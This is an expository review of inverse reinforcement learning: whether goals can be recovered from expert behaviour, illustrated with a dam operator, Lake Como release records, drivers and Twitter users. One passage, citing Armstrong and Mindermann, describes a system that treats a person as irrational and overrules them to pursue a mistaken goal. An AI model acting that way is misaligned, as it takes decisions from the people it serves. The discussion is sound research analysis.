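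People also reason only a limited number of steps ahead about one another. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, model this in drivers. A level-0 driver is short-sighted, a level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is at level 0, and so on. Their method infers each driver's level along with the reward. Suppose a driver is equally likely to be at level 1 or level 2, and would give way 90% of the time at level 1 but 30% at level 2. Seeing the driver give way once raises the probability of level 1 from 50% to 75%. On real driving data, the method explained drivers' behaviour better than one that fixes in advance who leads and who follows. This is encouraging, but a more flexible model can fit behaviour better without getting the rewards right.

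*Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) notes that a demonstration may also look poor because the expert is sensitive to risk or is teaching. An operator training a successor might open the gates early just to show how the lake responds.

### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an analyst can infer without assuming anything about the expert's mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and all of their biases. A planner and a reward fit the person's policy π if

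$$p(R) = \pi$$

To isolate the problem, they assume the analyst already knows what the person would do in every state, so collecting more data cannot help.

Fitting pairs are easy to construct. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that does with a reward what *p* would do with its opposite, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If *p* finds the best policy, −*p* finds the worst one. Reversing both the planner and the reward changes nothing:

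$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

The table gives four accounts of the same dam operator. All of them predict exactly the same releases.

| Planner | Reward | What the operator is like |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: finds the best policy | Penalties for floods and shortages | Wants a dry town and watered farms, and manages the lake well |
| Anti-rational: finds the worst policy | Bonuses for floods and shortages | Wants disasters, and always chooses the worst way to cause them |
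| Greedy: takes the action with the highest reward today | 1 for whatever the operator does, 0 for anything else | Wants only to do what they already do |
| Indifferent: follows this policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |

Every reward function fits the expert's decisions, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores it. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 2017 result by Everitt and co-authors about acting without knowing the reward. Whatever policy someone chooses, some possible reward makes their loss at least half the worst possible loss.

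Potential shaping causes a milder problem, because observing a perfect expert in enough different environments can resolve it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that extra environments may not help when the planner is unknown. They are clearly right about the anti-rational account, because reversing both signs leaves the predictions unchanged in every environment. The greedy account is easier to test. If holding water at a low lake always earns a reward of 1, the account predicts that the operator will still hold water in a drought that makes holding useless. If the operator starts releasing water instead, the account is refuted, unless the reward can depend on whether there is a drought.

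### Why simplicity does not settle it

The anti-rational operator seems far-fetched, and a natural response is to prefer the simplest account that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the operator. A short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into the operator's policy.
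2. Another short instruction turns the policy into the greedy account or the indifferent one.
3. Neither of these accounts can therefore be much more complex than the simplest pair.

If the simplest pair takes a million bits to describe and the extra instructions take 200, the greedy account takes at most 1,000,200 bits. The anti-rational account is just as close to the rational one, because "reverse both signs" is also a short instruction.

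However, accounts that are "close" in complexity can still differ greatly in probability. In the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves an account's probability, so a gap of only 10 bits makes one account 1,024 times as likely as another. The argument does not establish whether the rational or anti-rational account is simpler, or by how much, and the answers may depend on the programming language. A NIPS referee made a related objection to the submitted version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), saying that the results depended on a constant that might be large and asking for an upper limit on it.

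Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the greedy and indifferent ones, and they support this with evidence about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's mistakes would have to include many such details. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so dividing behaviour into goals and errors requires information that is not in the behaviour. The same referee first called this assumption unjustified, but found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

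The argument therefore shows that we have no reason to trust a preference for simplicity to pick the right account, although it does not prove that such a preference would pick the wrong one. The anti-rational account is the hardest to dismiss because it does not depend on the conjecture.

In physics, a tie of this kind would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, considers two theories that make identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but either theory will do for making predictions. A tie between goals does matter, because someone who wants to help the operator has to decide whether to prevent floods or cause them.

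### Assumptions and evidence that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational, because observation alone cannot supply them. They note that people routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions.

Modest assumptions about the reward can rule out several of these accounts. GIRL's ban on negative weights excludes the anti-rational account. Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of flood safety and water supply, with weights that add up to 1, also excludes the greedy and indifferent accounts. But we cannot tell from these assumptions how large a bias is. The operator who expects floods 10% of the time and counts each as 20 units of harm fits them, as does the one who expects floods 20% of the time and counts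 each as 10.

Beliefs are easier to separate from priorities when the reward is known, as in the study of tennis serves by Anderson and co-authors (2025), which Rawat and Rust discuss. The reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, the state is the score, and the action is the direction of the serve.

An analyst can infer the server's beliefs from how often the server chooses each serve. Suppose the server needs one more point to win the game, and losing the point would bring the score back to deuce, where the server expects to win the game 70% of the time. Winning the point is worth 0.3 more than losing it. If the server serves wide 60% of the time and down the middle 40%, and σ is 0.1, the difference in value between the two serves under the softmax model is 0.1 × log 1.5 = 0.041. Dividing by 0.3 gives 0.135, so the server believes that a wide serve wins the point about 14 percentage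 points more often. At this score, the choices reveal only the difference between the server's believed chances of winning the point with each serve. Anderson and co-authors also had to restrict the form that the server's beliefs could take.

A dam has no rulebook that defines the reward, but a water authority could create one by asking the operator to manage a simulated lake for a published score. If the operator's water releases consistently differed from the best-scoring ones, the cause would be a bias or a false belief. The analyst could allow for this when interpreting the archive of the operator's past decisions, assuming the operator makes the same mistakes on the real lake.

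Researchers have tried to build better planners into their methods by adding detail to the model by hand (Chan, Critch and Dragan) and by trying to learn the planner from data (Shah and colleagues), both cited in Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Adding biases by hand covers only those the analyst has thought of. Evans and co-authors, for example, inferred people's preferences together with short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. A learned planner is more flexible, but it still needs a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method that starts from a softmax-like planner and adapts it to a systematically irrational agent, which amounts to assuming that people are close to rational.

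Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning relies on the cards in the first and on Bob's behavior in the second. At the dam, a control-room log could provide similar evidence by recording whether the operator checked the storm forecast or the farms' water orders before choosing a release. With a human brain, it is hard to know what each internal signal represents.

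People may also fail to do something because they can't. Lee and colleagues had 28 people work with a robot on a shopping task in which only the person knew the shopping list and neither partner could pick up every item. The robot kept one estimate of what the person wanted and another of what the person could do, which it updated by counting successes and failures. Their approach made both estimates more accurate, and the teams earned higher rewards. Similarly, an analyst of a dam archive would want to know when a gate was jammed.

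### Doing better than the expert

Separating the operator's goals from their mistakes hardly matters if a controller only has to match the operator on the same lake, because all four accounts lead to the same releases. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that the distinction becomes central when we want a system to make better decisions than the people it learned from.

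In Christiano's "easy" version of the problem, the analyst has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thinks this version is still unsolved. A perfectly accurate model of the person would only reproduce the person's decisions, including the mistakes. To improve on those decisions, a system needs a model of the mistakes to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard. Ordinary machine learning cannot supply this model because it optimizes for accurate prediction, which does not distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

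Christiano also expects that describing how people fall short of rationality would be about as hard as describing all of their behaviour. This is a judgement about human psychology, not a proven result. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Choosing a dam's daily releases is closer to driving, because the objectives are few and the physics is well understood, while deciding whether the valley should build a second dam is closer to designing a city.

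Within a narrow domain, a method that correctly models an expert's errors can outperform that expert. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, tested this with simulated experts who chose by the softmax rule. Their program was given the transition probabilities and inferred both the reward and the expert's consistency, using 10,000 samples from the posterior. It then computed the best policy for the inferred reward, without the expert's randomness.

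They ran the test on random decision problems with four actions and on random mazes in which each move succeeded 70% of the time, and averaged the results over 100 environments. The program's policies beat the experts' own in every setting, even when the experts were nearly optimal, and they improved as the demonstrations got longer. On average, none of the three older methods improved on the expert. These were Ng and Russell's linear program, Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method and a game-theoretic method by Syed and Schapire. Syed and Schapire's method stayed close to the expert's performance, perhaps because it cautiously guards against the worst case.

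The simulated experts made exactly the kind of error that the program assumed. The experiment therefore shows that an analyst can recover a useful reward despite random slips, but it does not test biases. A bias such as the operator's habit of holding water can make the same procedure go wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann also warn about systems that try to correct people. A system that models a person as irrational can increase its estimate of that person's reward by making decisions for them. If it has mistaken a preference for a bias, it will then overrule the person to pursue the wrong goal.

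### When the model is almost right

Even a good model of the expert will be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate set out a framework for asking how much this matters. The analyst assumes a behavioural model *f*, which gives the policy that each reward would produce, but the expert actually follows a different model *g*. With unlimited data, the analyst arrives at a reward *R̂* that satisfies

$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$$

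where *R*\* is the true reward. For the softmax model, they show that the mismatch is harmless exactly when the expert always behaves as the assumed model would under an equivalent reward, meaning one that ranks all policies in the same order.

A wrong σ passes this test because it has the same effect as rescaling every reward. But the ranking of policies on one lake may not determine the exchange rate between floods and shortages, so a wrong σ can still change the estimate of that rate, as it did for the operator who released on 80% of high-lake mornings.

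Other errors can be serious even when they are small. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the analyst's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

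The two-level lake shows why. As before, releasing earns 0.5 and holding earns 0, while holding leads to a high lake tomorrow and releasing to a low one. The operator's discount factor is 0.9, but the analyst assumes 0.91. The following reward then fits the operator's decisions perfectly:

| Lake today | Release | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 91 |
| High | −99.5 | −9 |

This is the true reward with potential shaping, using a potential of 100 for the high lake. With a discount factor of 0.91, releasing is correctly rated better than holding by 0.5, but with 0.9, holding is rated better by 0.5. A controller that also used 0.91 would still behave correctly on this lake. The harm occurs when someone later combines the recovered reward with the correct discount factor of 0.9.

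An error in the weather forecast can do the same. Suppose the analyst thinks rain is 50% likely and recovers a reward of 100.5 for releasing when it rains and −99.5 for releasing when it stays dry. The average reward for releasing is 0.5, so the fit is perfect. If the true chance of rain is 49%, the average is −1.5, and releasing looks worse than holding.

Both examples need rewards about 200 times larger than what is really at stake, and a smaller error in the discount factor would need even larger ones. With an assumed discount factor of 0.901, the potential would have to exceed 500. The theorems cover the worst case among all possible rewards, but an analyst who uses a flood penalty and a shortfall penalty has excluded most of the extreme ones. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards this way but warn that the true reward must remain in the set. Repeating the analysis with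 several plausible discount factors would show whether the estimated weights are sensitive to this error.

They also prove that a small error in the estimated policy can cause a large error in the reward. Under the softmax model, an operator who releases on 50.5% of mornings prefers releasing, and one who releases on 49.5% prefers holding. It would take about 10,000 mornings to tell them apart. Confusing the two does almost no harm if the operator is nearly indifferent because little is at stake, but it could do a lot of harm if the operator cares a great deal and chooses erratically. It is impossible to tell from the release records alone which is the case.

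Hong and colleagues (2022) measured error by the ordinary distance between two lists of reward numbers. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be huge for two rewards that rank all policies identically, such as a reward and the same reward multiplied by a thousand, and tiny for two rewards that rank them in opposite orders, if both are close to zero. Hong and colleagues also assumed that a single reward fits the data best, but potential shaping usually makes this false unless the analyst restricts the possible rewards.

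## What has been learned about real experts who differ or change their priorities?

The methods described so far look for a single reward that explains a set of records. But two people who take turns running a dam may have different priorities, and one person's priorities may change after a bad flood. In the example with three release policies, suppose one operator cares mostly about the town and keeps the lake low, while a colleague cares mostly about the farms and keeps it full. If each is in charge half the time, their combined record is worse on both floods and shortfall than keeping the lake at the middle level. Each operator makes the best choice for their own priorities, but an analyst who treats them as one person will find no sensible weights that explain the record.

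### Grouping experts by goal

If the analyst knew which records came from people with the same priorities, inferring each group's weights would be an ordinary inverse problem. If the analyst knew the weights, sorting the records into groups would be easy. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, handle the case where the analyst knows neither by alternating between the two tasks. Their algorithm starts with random weights for each group and calculates the probability *z<sub>ij</sub>* that trajectory *i* belongs to group *j*:

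$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \prod_{t} \pi_j(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\sum_{l} \rho_l \prod_{t} \pi_l(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

Here ρ<sub>*j*</sub> is the estimated share of trajectories that belong to group *j*, and π<sub>*j*</sub> is the softmax policy for that group's current weights. The algorithm then re-estimates each group's weights, counting each trajectory in proportion to its probability of belonging to the group, and updates the shares. It repeats both steps many times.

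Suppose there are two groups of operators of equal size. Flood-averse operators release water on 80% of high-lake mornings, and the others on 40%. A record of four releases and one hold has a probability of 0.082 under the flood-averse policy and 0.015 under the other, so there is an 84% probability that it comes from a flood-averse operator. In the next step, it counts as 0.84 of a record for that group and 0.16 for the other. With eight releases and two holds, the probability that the operator is flood-averse rises to 97%.

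Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also use the groups to decide how to act for someone new. They calculate the probability that this person belongs to each group, then plan with the average of the groups' rewards, weighted by these probabilities. This gives the highest average return, but if two groups want opposite things, the policy may suit neither.

Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning*, apply the grouping idea to human drivers and Twitter users, and then look for changes over time at Lake Como. They use a version by Ramponi and co-authors that replaces the softmax probabilities with Σ-GIRL's measure of how nearly the slopes cancel, so it needs no model of the environment. The researchers know who produced each trajectory, so the algorithm assigns people to groups, not single trajectories. The weights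 for group *j* solve

$$\min_{w_j \ge 0,\ \sum_l w_{j,l} = 1}\ \sum_{i} z_{ij}\, n_i \left\| \widehat{\nabla_\theta \psi}^{(i)} w_j \right\|^2$$

where *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of trajectories from person *i*, and the norm allows for noise in that person's slopes as Σ-GIRL does. Pooling people in this way helps when each has supplied only a few trajectories, because separate estimates would be very noisy.

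In both versions, the analyst has to choose the number of groups. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) infer it from the data in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Before looking at a trajectory's actions, their algorithm sets the probability that the trajectory joins each existing group in proportion to the group's size, and the probability that it starts a new group in proportion to a number α. Suppose there are ten trajectories and α is 1. If six of the other nine are in one group and three are in another, the tenth has a 0.6 probability of joining the first group, 0.3 of joining the second and 0.1 of starting a new one. The algorithm then adjusts these probabilities according to how well each group's policy predicts the trajectory. The analyst still has some influence, because a larger α tends to produce more groups. Bighashdel and colleagues tested the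 method on three simulated benchmarks.

### Ten drivers on a simulated highway

In the driving study, ten people drove on a simulated three-lane highway. Each recorded 50 trajectories of 40 seconds, which makes about 5.5 hours of driving in total. The drivers decided only when to change lanes, while the simulator controlled the speed and kept a safe distance from the car ahead. The reward had three features, all of them penalties:

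- *Free right* applies whenever the driver could move to the right.
- *Lane change* applies once at the start of each change.
- *Distance ahead* grows as the gap to the car in front shrinks. It also stands in for speed, because the simulator slows the car when the gap gets too small.

Likmeta and colleagues set the number of groups to four.

| Drivers | Free right | Lane change | Distance ahead | Driving style |
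|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Eve, Grace | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 | Kept right and overtook slow cars |
| Bob, Carol, Chuck, Dan, Erin | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 | Rarely used the right lane and kept their speed up |
| Craig | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Moved right as soon as possible |
| Judy | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 | Kept right but changed lanes rarely and slowly |

Lane changes have zero weight in the two larger groups, but the other two features are enough to discourage pointless ones, which reduce speed and often leave a free lane on the right. The zero weight therefore does not mean that these drivers enjoyed weaving through traffic.

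The researchers then used a standard method to group the same drivers by how similar their feature totals were. The groups were quite different. Bob and Dan joined Alice, Eve and Grace. Craig and Judy formed a second group, Carol and Erin formed a third, and Chuck was alone.

Feature totals describe what happened during the drives, while the inferred weights depend on how the totals would have changed if the person had driven slightly differently. Neither Craig nor Judy ever moved left, which may be why their totals were similar. But Craig moved right at the first opportunity and Judy hesitated, so the algorithm gave them very different weights. Chuck's totals were far from Carol's and Erin's, but the algorithm inferred the same priorities for all three. This can happen because several policies can be equally good under the same reward. For example, if two features both have a weight of 0.5,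 a driver with totals of −2 and −6 gets the same return as one with −5 and −3.

Circumstances also affect behaviour. Giuliani, in *Putting Humans in the Loop*, describes how 170 Californian reservoirs were grouped by their monthly storage between 1955 and 2016. The reservoirs that emptied markedly and refilled in spring were in the Sierra Nevada and had the highest average elevation, while those with stable levels were the largest. An analyst comparing these groups could mistake the effects of snow for a difference in the operators' priorities.

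The groups of drivers are harder to verify, because there were no true weights to compare them with. Likmeta and colleagues trained a clone of each driver and tested it on the other members of the same group, and the clones often predicted the others' actions poorly. They take this as a sign that people with the same goal can behave differently, but it could also mean that some members of a group did not share a goal.

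They also trained a driving program on each group's reward and compared its return with the drivers' own. For three of the groups, the program did best, the group's members came close, and the other drivers did poorly. This is weaker support than it seems, because the algorithm had chosen each reward to suit the group's members, and two of these groups had only one member. For Bob, Carol, Chuck, Dan and Erin, the training failed, and the program scored lower than the human drivers on the reward it was trained to maximise. The training procedure could be at fault, but the reward for half of the drivers still lacks this support.

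Craig's weight of 1.00 is another reason for caution, because Likmeta and colleagues say that such extreme weights usually result from badly designed features. Their choice of four groups has better support. Adding groups always reduces the algorithm's loss, which measures how badly the weights fit, but when they tried more than four, the extra groups had nearly the same weights as existing ones.

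The Twitter study covered 14 accounts and used 468,304 posts by these accounts and the accounts they followed, from November 2018 to January 2019. The features were the popularity of the posts a user shared, the number of recent shares and the time since the last one. One of the three groups, which consisted mostly of commercial accounts, put a weight of 0.78 on popularity. The researchers did not know which posts each user had seen, so they assumed a 1% chance that a user had seen any given post. Many of the recorded decisions not to share a post may therefore never have happened.

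People can also differ in skill while wanting the same thing. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, sort demonstrators into ranks and look for reward weights that give better ranks higher returns and make the gaps between ranks as wide as possible. Weaker demonstrators are useful because a good one may avoid a bad area entirely and so provide no evidence about which parts of it are worst. On a simulated grid, the resulting policy outperformed one from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm by at least 20%.

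Castro and colleagues applied the method to GPS records from 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou and ranked the drivers by how little of the day they spent without a passenger. This ranking assumes that all the drivers wanted to be occupied as much as possible. A driver who preferred a long lunch break would count as unskilled, even though he only had different priorities.

### The operator of Lake Como

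Lake Como drains a catchment of 4,552 square kilometres, and the dam can store 254 million cubic metres of water. The river Adda carries the released water to eight hydroelectric plants and to canals that irrigate 1,400 square kilometres of farmland. The city of Como is at the lowest point of the shore, at the end of a branch with no outlet. The snowmelt that the operator can store for the farms arrives between May and July.

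Likmeta and colleagues had daily lake levels, inflows and releases from 1946 to 2010. They described each day by the lake level, the previous day's inflow, the current demand and the releases of the previous two days. For the behavioural cloning step, they modelled the day's release as a normal distribution whose mean was a linear function of these five quantities and whose variance they fixed in advance. A linear rule cannot capture an operator who increases releases slightly as the lake rises, then sharply once it nears the city's streets. The five quantities also leave out snowpack and weather forecasts, so any responses to them look random.

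The reward has three features. The text describes them as the daily shortage of water for the farms, a flood penalty for small releases when the lake is high, and a drought penalty for large releases when the lake is low. The printed formulas do not quite match these descriptions. With *r* for the release and *d* for the farms' demand, both the PDF and the web version of the article define the supply feature as

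$$\phi^{D} = \max(r-d,\,0)$$

If the farms need 150 units and the operator releases 100, the printed formula gives zero, despite the 50-unit shortfall. If the operator releases 200, it gives 50. Since no weight can be negative, the formula would reward an operator for releasing more than the farms need and would not penalize releasing less. A formula that fits the text would be −max(*d* − *r*, 0), which gives −50 and 0 in these two cases. The printed version is probably a misprint, but if the researchers' program used it, the "supply" weight would measure a preference for surplus releases, which lower the lake and so mainly help to prevent floods.

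The other two formulas depend only on the release:

$$\phi^{F} = -\left(\frac{120-r}{115}\right)^2 \ \text{for } 5\le r\le 120, \qquad \phi^{L} = -\left(\frac{r-5}{495}\right)^2 \ \text{for } 5\le r\le 500$$

The flood penalty φ<sup>*F*</sup> is 0 for larger releases and −1 for smaller ones. (The printed conditions overlap, and this is the reading that avoids a sudden jump.) The drought penalty φ<sup>*L*</sup> is 0 for smaller releases and −1 for larger ones. According to the text, the penalties depend on the lake level, but the formulas don't include it, so a release of 60 gets a flood penalty of 0.27 and a drought penalty of 0.01 whether the lake is full or nearly empty. If the program followed the formulas, the flood weight would measure a dislike of small releases in general.

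When Likmeta and colleagues treated all 65 years as one period, the weights were 0.47 for floods, 0.34 for supply and 0.19 for drought. They read this as a slight priority for flood control. But the flood penalty is at most 1 per day, while a shortage can be much larger. Unless the researchers rescaled the features first, a supply shortage of only 1.4 units would count as much as the worst possible flood penalty. Comparing weights between periods is safer because the units stay the same.

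A comparison with policies that Giuliani and co-authors computed in 2019 provides independent evidence for the priority on floods. These policies are *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that none can do better on one objective without doing worse on another. The historical releases were close to Pareto-efficient. They did very well on flood control but led to large water shortages. This supports the general direction of the weights for the whole record but does not show whether the priorities changed.

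### Searching for changes in priorities

To look for changes, the researchers treated each year as one trajectory and divided the record into *regimes*, periods of consecutive years during which the weights stay the same. They did not use the grouping algorithm with each year as a separate person, because it could put 1950, 1973 and 2001 in one group, and an operator's priorities are unlikely to jump back and forth like that.

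There are 635,376 ways to divide 65 years into five such periods. The algorithm avoids trying them all by first finding the best weights for every possible run of consecutive years, which takes about 2,100 calculations. It then builds up the best division step by step:

$$F_k(v) = \min_{u<v}\left[F_{k-1}(u) + \ell(u+1,\,v)\right]$$

*F<sub>k</sub>*(*v*) is the lowest loss when *k* regimes cover the years up to *v*, and ℓ(*u*+1, *v*) is the loss when a single set of weights is used for the years from *u*+1 to *v*. The best division into five regimes consists of a final regime and the best division of the earlier years into four, so the algorithm only has to find where the final regime starts.

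As a simplified example, suppose that the flood weights estimated separately for six years are 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and that the loss is the sum of squared differences from each regime's average. One regime gives a loss of 0.39. Two regimes, with the change after the third year, reduce it to 0.013. Adding a third reduces it only to 0.012, so the third regime probably fits noise. Because additional regimes can always reduce the loss a little, analysts look for the point where the improvements become small, often called the elbow.

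At Lake Como, the largest improvement came from moving from one regime to two. Likmeta and colleagues judged from the elbow that four or five regimes were suitable, and chose five because they were the easiest to interpret. The first two regimes, 1946–1949 and 1950–1959, leaned towards flood control. The table compares the other three with the weights for the whole record. The article does not state the drought weight for 1960–1988 or the flood weight for 2003–2010, but the three weights must add up to 1.

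| Period | Flood | Supply | Drought | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–2010 as one regime | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 | |
| 1960–1988 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 | Highest lake level on record in 1987 |
| 1989–2002 | 0.94 | At most 0.06 | At most 0.06 | Further floods |
| 2003–2010 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.59 | Extreme droughts in 2003, 2005 and 2006 |

The weights for the whole record do not describe any of these three periods well. The researchers think the operator settled into a stable policy after 1960, became much more cautious about floods after 1987, and turned to saving water when the droughts came.

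### Did the operator's priorities really change?

Likmeta and colleagues considered historical events at the lake when they chose five regimes, so the result was likely to match those events and the match is not independent evidence. They acknowledge that they could not settle the number of regimes from the data alone and needed expert knowledge of the lake.

The dates do not fit perfectly either. The record flood happened in 1987, but the flood-control regime starts in 1989, and the researchers wonder why it does not start in 1988. Perhaps the operator took more than a year to change how it ran the dam, or the later floods mattered more. The boundary could also be off by a year because single years are noisy. The article gives no range of uncertainty for the dates, so we cannot tell how surprising a two-year delay is.

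The weights in the last two regimes are also suspiciously extreme. If they are right, the operator cared about almost nothing except floods until 2002 and not at all about floods from 2003. It is hard to believe that anyone running this dam would be indifferent to flooding the city of Como. Likmeta and colleagues associate this kind of result with poor features. The last regime also contains only eight yearly trajectories, too few for Σ-GIRL to estimate the noise in the slopes reliably. A real but moderate shift in priorities could easily produce such extreme estimates.

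Unusual weather can also distort the weights, because an operator has to choose a policy before knowing how wet the year will be. Suppose an operator gives flood safety and supply equal weight. In wet years, raising the average release by one unit would improve the flood total by 3 and reduce the supply total by 1. In dry years, it would improve the flood total by 1 and reduce the supply total by 3. Over equal numbers of wet and dry years, these effects average 2 and −2, which correctly gives a flood weight of 0.5. But an analyst who saw only wet years would infer a flood weight of 0.25, because with hindsight the operator kept too much water. An analyst who saw only dry years would infer 0.75. Lake Como showed the opposite pattern, with a high flood weight in a period with several floods and a flood weight of zero in a period of drought. This distortion therefore cannot explain the pattern,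 and may have hidden part of a real change.

A badly chosen supply feature could explain more of the apparent change in priorities. The feature is proportional to the shortage, so ten days with a shortage of 10 units count as much as one day with a shortage of 100. If crops can survive the small shortages but not the large one, an operator will try much harder to avoid the large one. In a severe drought, this operator would seem to care more about water supply than before, although only the circumstances had changed.

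Even if the operator did become more cautious after 1987, the reason might have been a new belief about flood risk rather than a new priority. After seeing the highest lake level on record, an operator may think another flood is more likely. The release records alone are not enough to distinguish this belief from a stronger dislike of floods. Mason, Giuliani and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Modeling Dynamic Preference Evolution in Multipurpose Water Resources Systems*, model such reactions with *availability bias*, the tendency to judge events as more likely when examples come easily to mind. If this happened at Lake Como, better information about flood risk could change the releases even if the operator's priorities stayed the same.

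A boundary between regimes could also simply mark the arrival of a new manager or new instructions from the authority that runs the dam. The study refers to "the operator" throughout, but one person is unlikely to have set the releases for 65 years. Staff records would help to distinguish these explanations.

The dam was new in 1946, and Likmeta and colleagues suggest that the operator was still trying out policies and learning how to run it until 1959. Σ-GIRL assumes that the operator's policy is already the best one for their priorities, so its results for the earliest regimes may reflect inexperience rather than preference. However, *Accounting for Human Learning When Inferring Human Preferences* reports that, in some small examples, observing someone who is still learning leads to better inferences about their preferences than observing someone whose policy is fixed. The records from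 1946 to 1959 could therefore be especially informative, but only if the analyst models the learning.

### Other studies of working operators

A hydropower reservoir in the Alps offers a cleaner test because the date of the change is known independently of the release records. The electricity market there moved from regulated to free trading, which gave the operator a new reason to change when it released water. In a 2018 doctoral thesis described by Likmeta and colleagues, Mason used inverse reinforcement learning to identify how the reservoir's operation changed in response. An analyst who knows the date can compare the weights before and after it without having to infer when the change happened. However, if the model leaves out market prices, a change in what electricity is worth at different times can look like a change in what the operator wants.

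Mason had first tested the algorithm on simulated releases, where the true trade-off was known. It recovered the trade-off and could distinguish between different formulas for the same objective. Distinguishing between formulas would be useful at Lake Como, where much depends on how the analyst defines a shortage or a flood.

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient Marine Vessel Operation*, Janardhan and Nayak (2025) use a family of methods that learn a reward by training a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's. They aim to operate vessels with less energy, so the reward is a step towards a better policy.

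*Modelling Tradeoffs Evolution in Multipurpose Water Systems Operation in Response to Extreme Events* (Mason, Gazzotti and colleagues, 2015) also examines changing priorities at Lake Como, but without inverse reinforcement learning. It represents the operator as a repeated negotiation between flood prevention and irrigation. A simulation of 50 years of operation reproduced the recorded releases well, including changes in the operator's aversion to risk after very wet and very dry periods.

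The later version that uses availability bias works similarly. Each virtual negotiator represents one objective and becomes more or less willing to compromise depending on how that objective has fared recently. Mason and colleagues tested this version on a synthetic lake, where it captured how the operator's preferences changed after extreme events.

The negotiation study of Lake Como and Likmeta and colleagues both conclude that extreme events changed how the operator ran the dam. Their agreement is some evidence for this because their methods are so different, but both studies rely on the history of the same lake. Likmeta and colleagues' regime search is stronger evidence in one respect, because its calculations don't link the weights to past floods or droughts. The negotiation model is designed to update the trade-off repeatedly, so its good fit shows that such updating can explain the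 releases, but doesn't rule out that fixed priorities with better features could explain them too.

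## How can one tell whether a recovered goal is right?

Nobody has observed the true weights that the operators of the Lake Como dam gave their goals, so researchers cannot check their estimates directly. The available tests are indirect, and a wrong reward can pass most of them.

### Predicting decisions held back from the analysis

An analyst can set aside part of the record, estimate the weights from the rest, and check how well they predict the decisions set aside. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and co-authors' taxi model predicted nearly 80% of the routes in such a holdout sample. Holding data back matters because analysts often revise a model repeatedly until it fits. Tests on the same data then tend to favour the model, as Todd and Wolpin (2023) point out in *The Best of Both Worlds*. For a dam, it is better to hold back whole years than random days, because Tuesday's release is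 easy to guess from Monday's and Wednesday's.

High predictive accuracy can be weak evidence that a recovered goal is right. Harold Zurcher replaced an engine in only 60 of 8,156 monthly decisions, so a rule that always predicts "keep" is right more than 99% of the time.

A behavioural clone is a better standard of comparison. If the clone predicts the held-back releases much better than the recovered reward does, the analyst has probably left out a feature or misjudged how the operator plans. If they predict equally well, the reward has passed the test, but every shaped version of it would pass too, and the analyst cannot use more data from the same lake to tell which of them would also predict releases in a drought.

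### Checking whether the expert could have done better

With a model of the lake, an analyst can also compute Pareto-efficient policies and see how close the expert came to them, as Giuliani and co-authors did for Lake Como. If policies can include random choices, every Pareto-efficient policy is best for some set of non-negative weights, so an operator whose decisions come close to these policies could have been maximising a weighted sum of the chosen features. This supports the general approach but not any particular weights. In the made-up example, all three release policies are Pareto-efficient, and at least one of them is best for each flood weight from 0 to 1.

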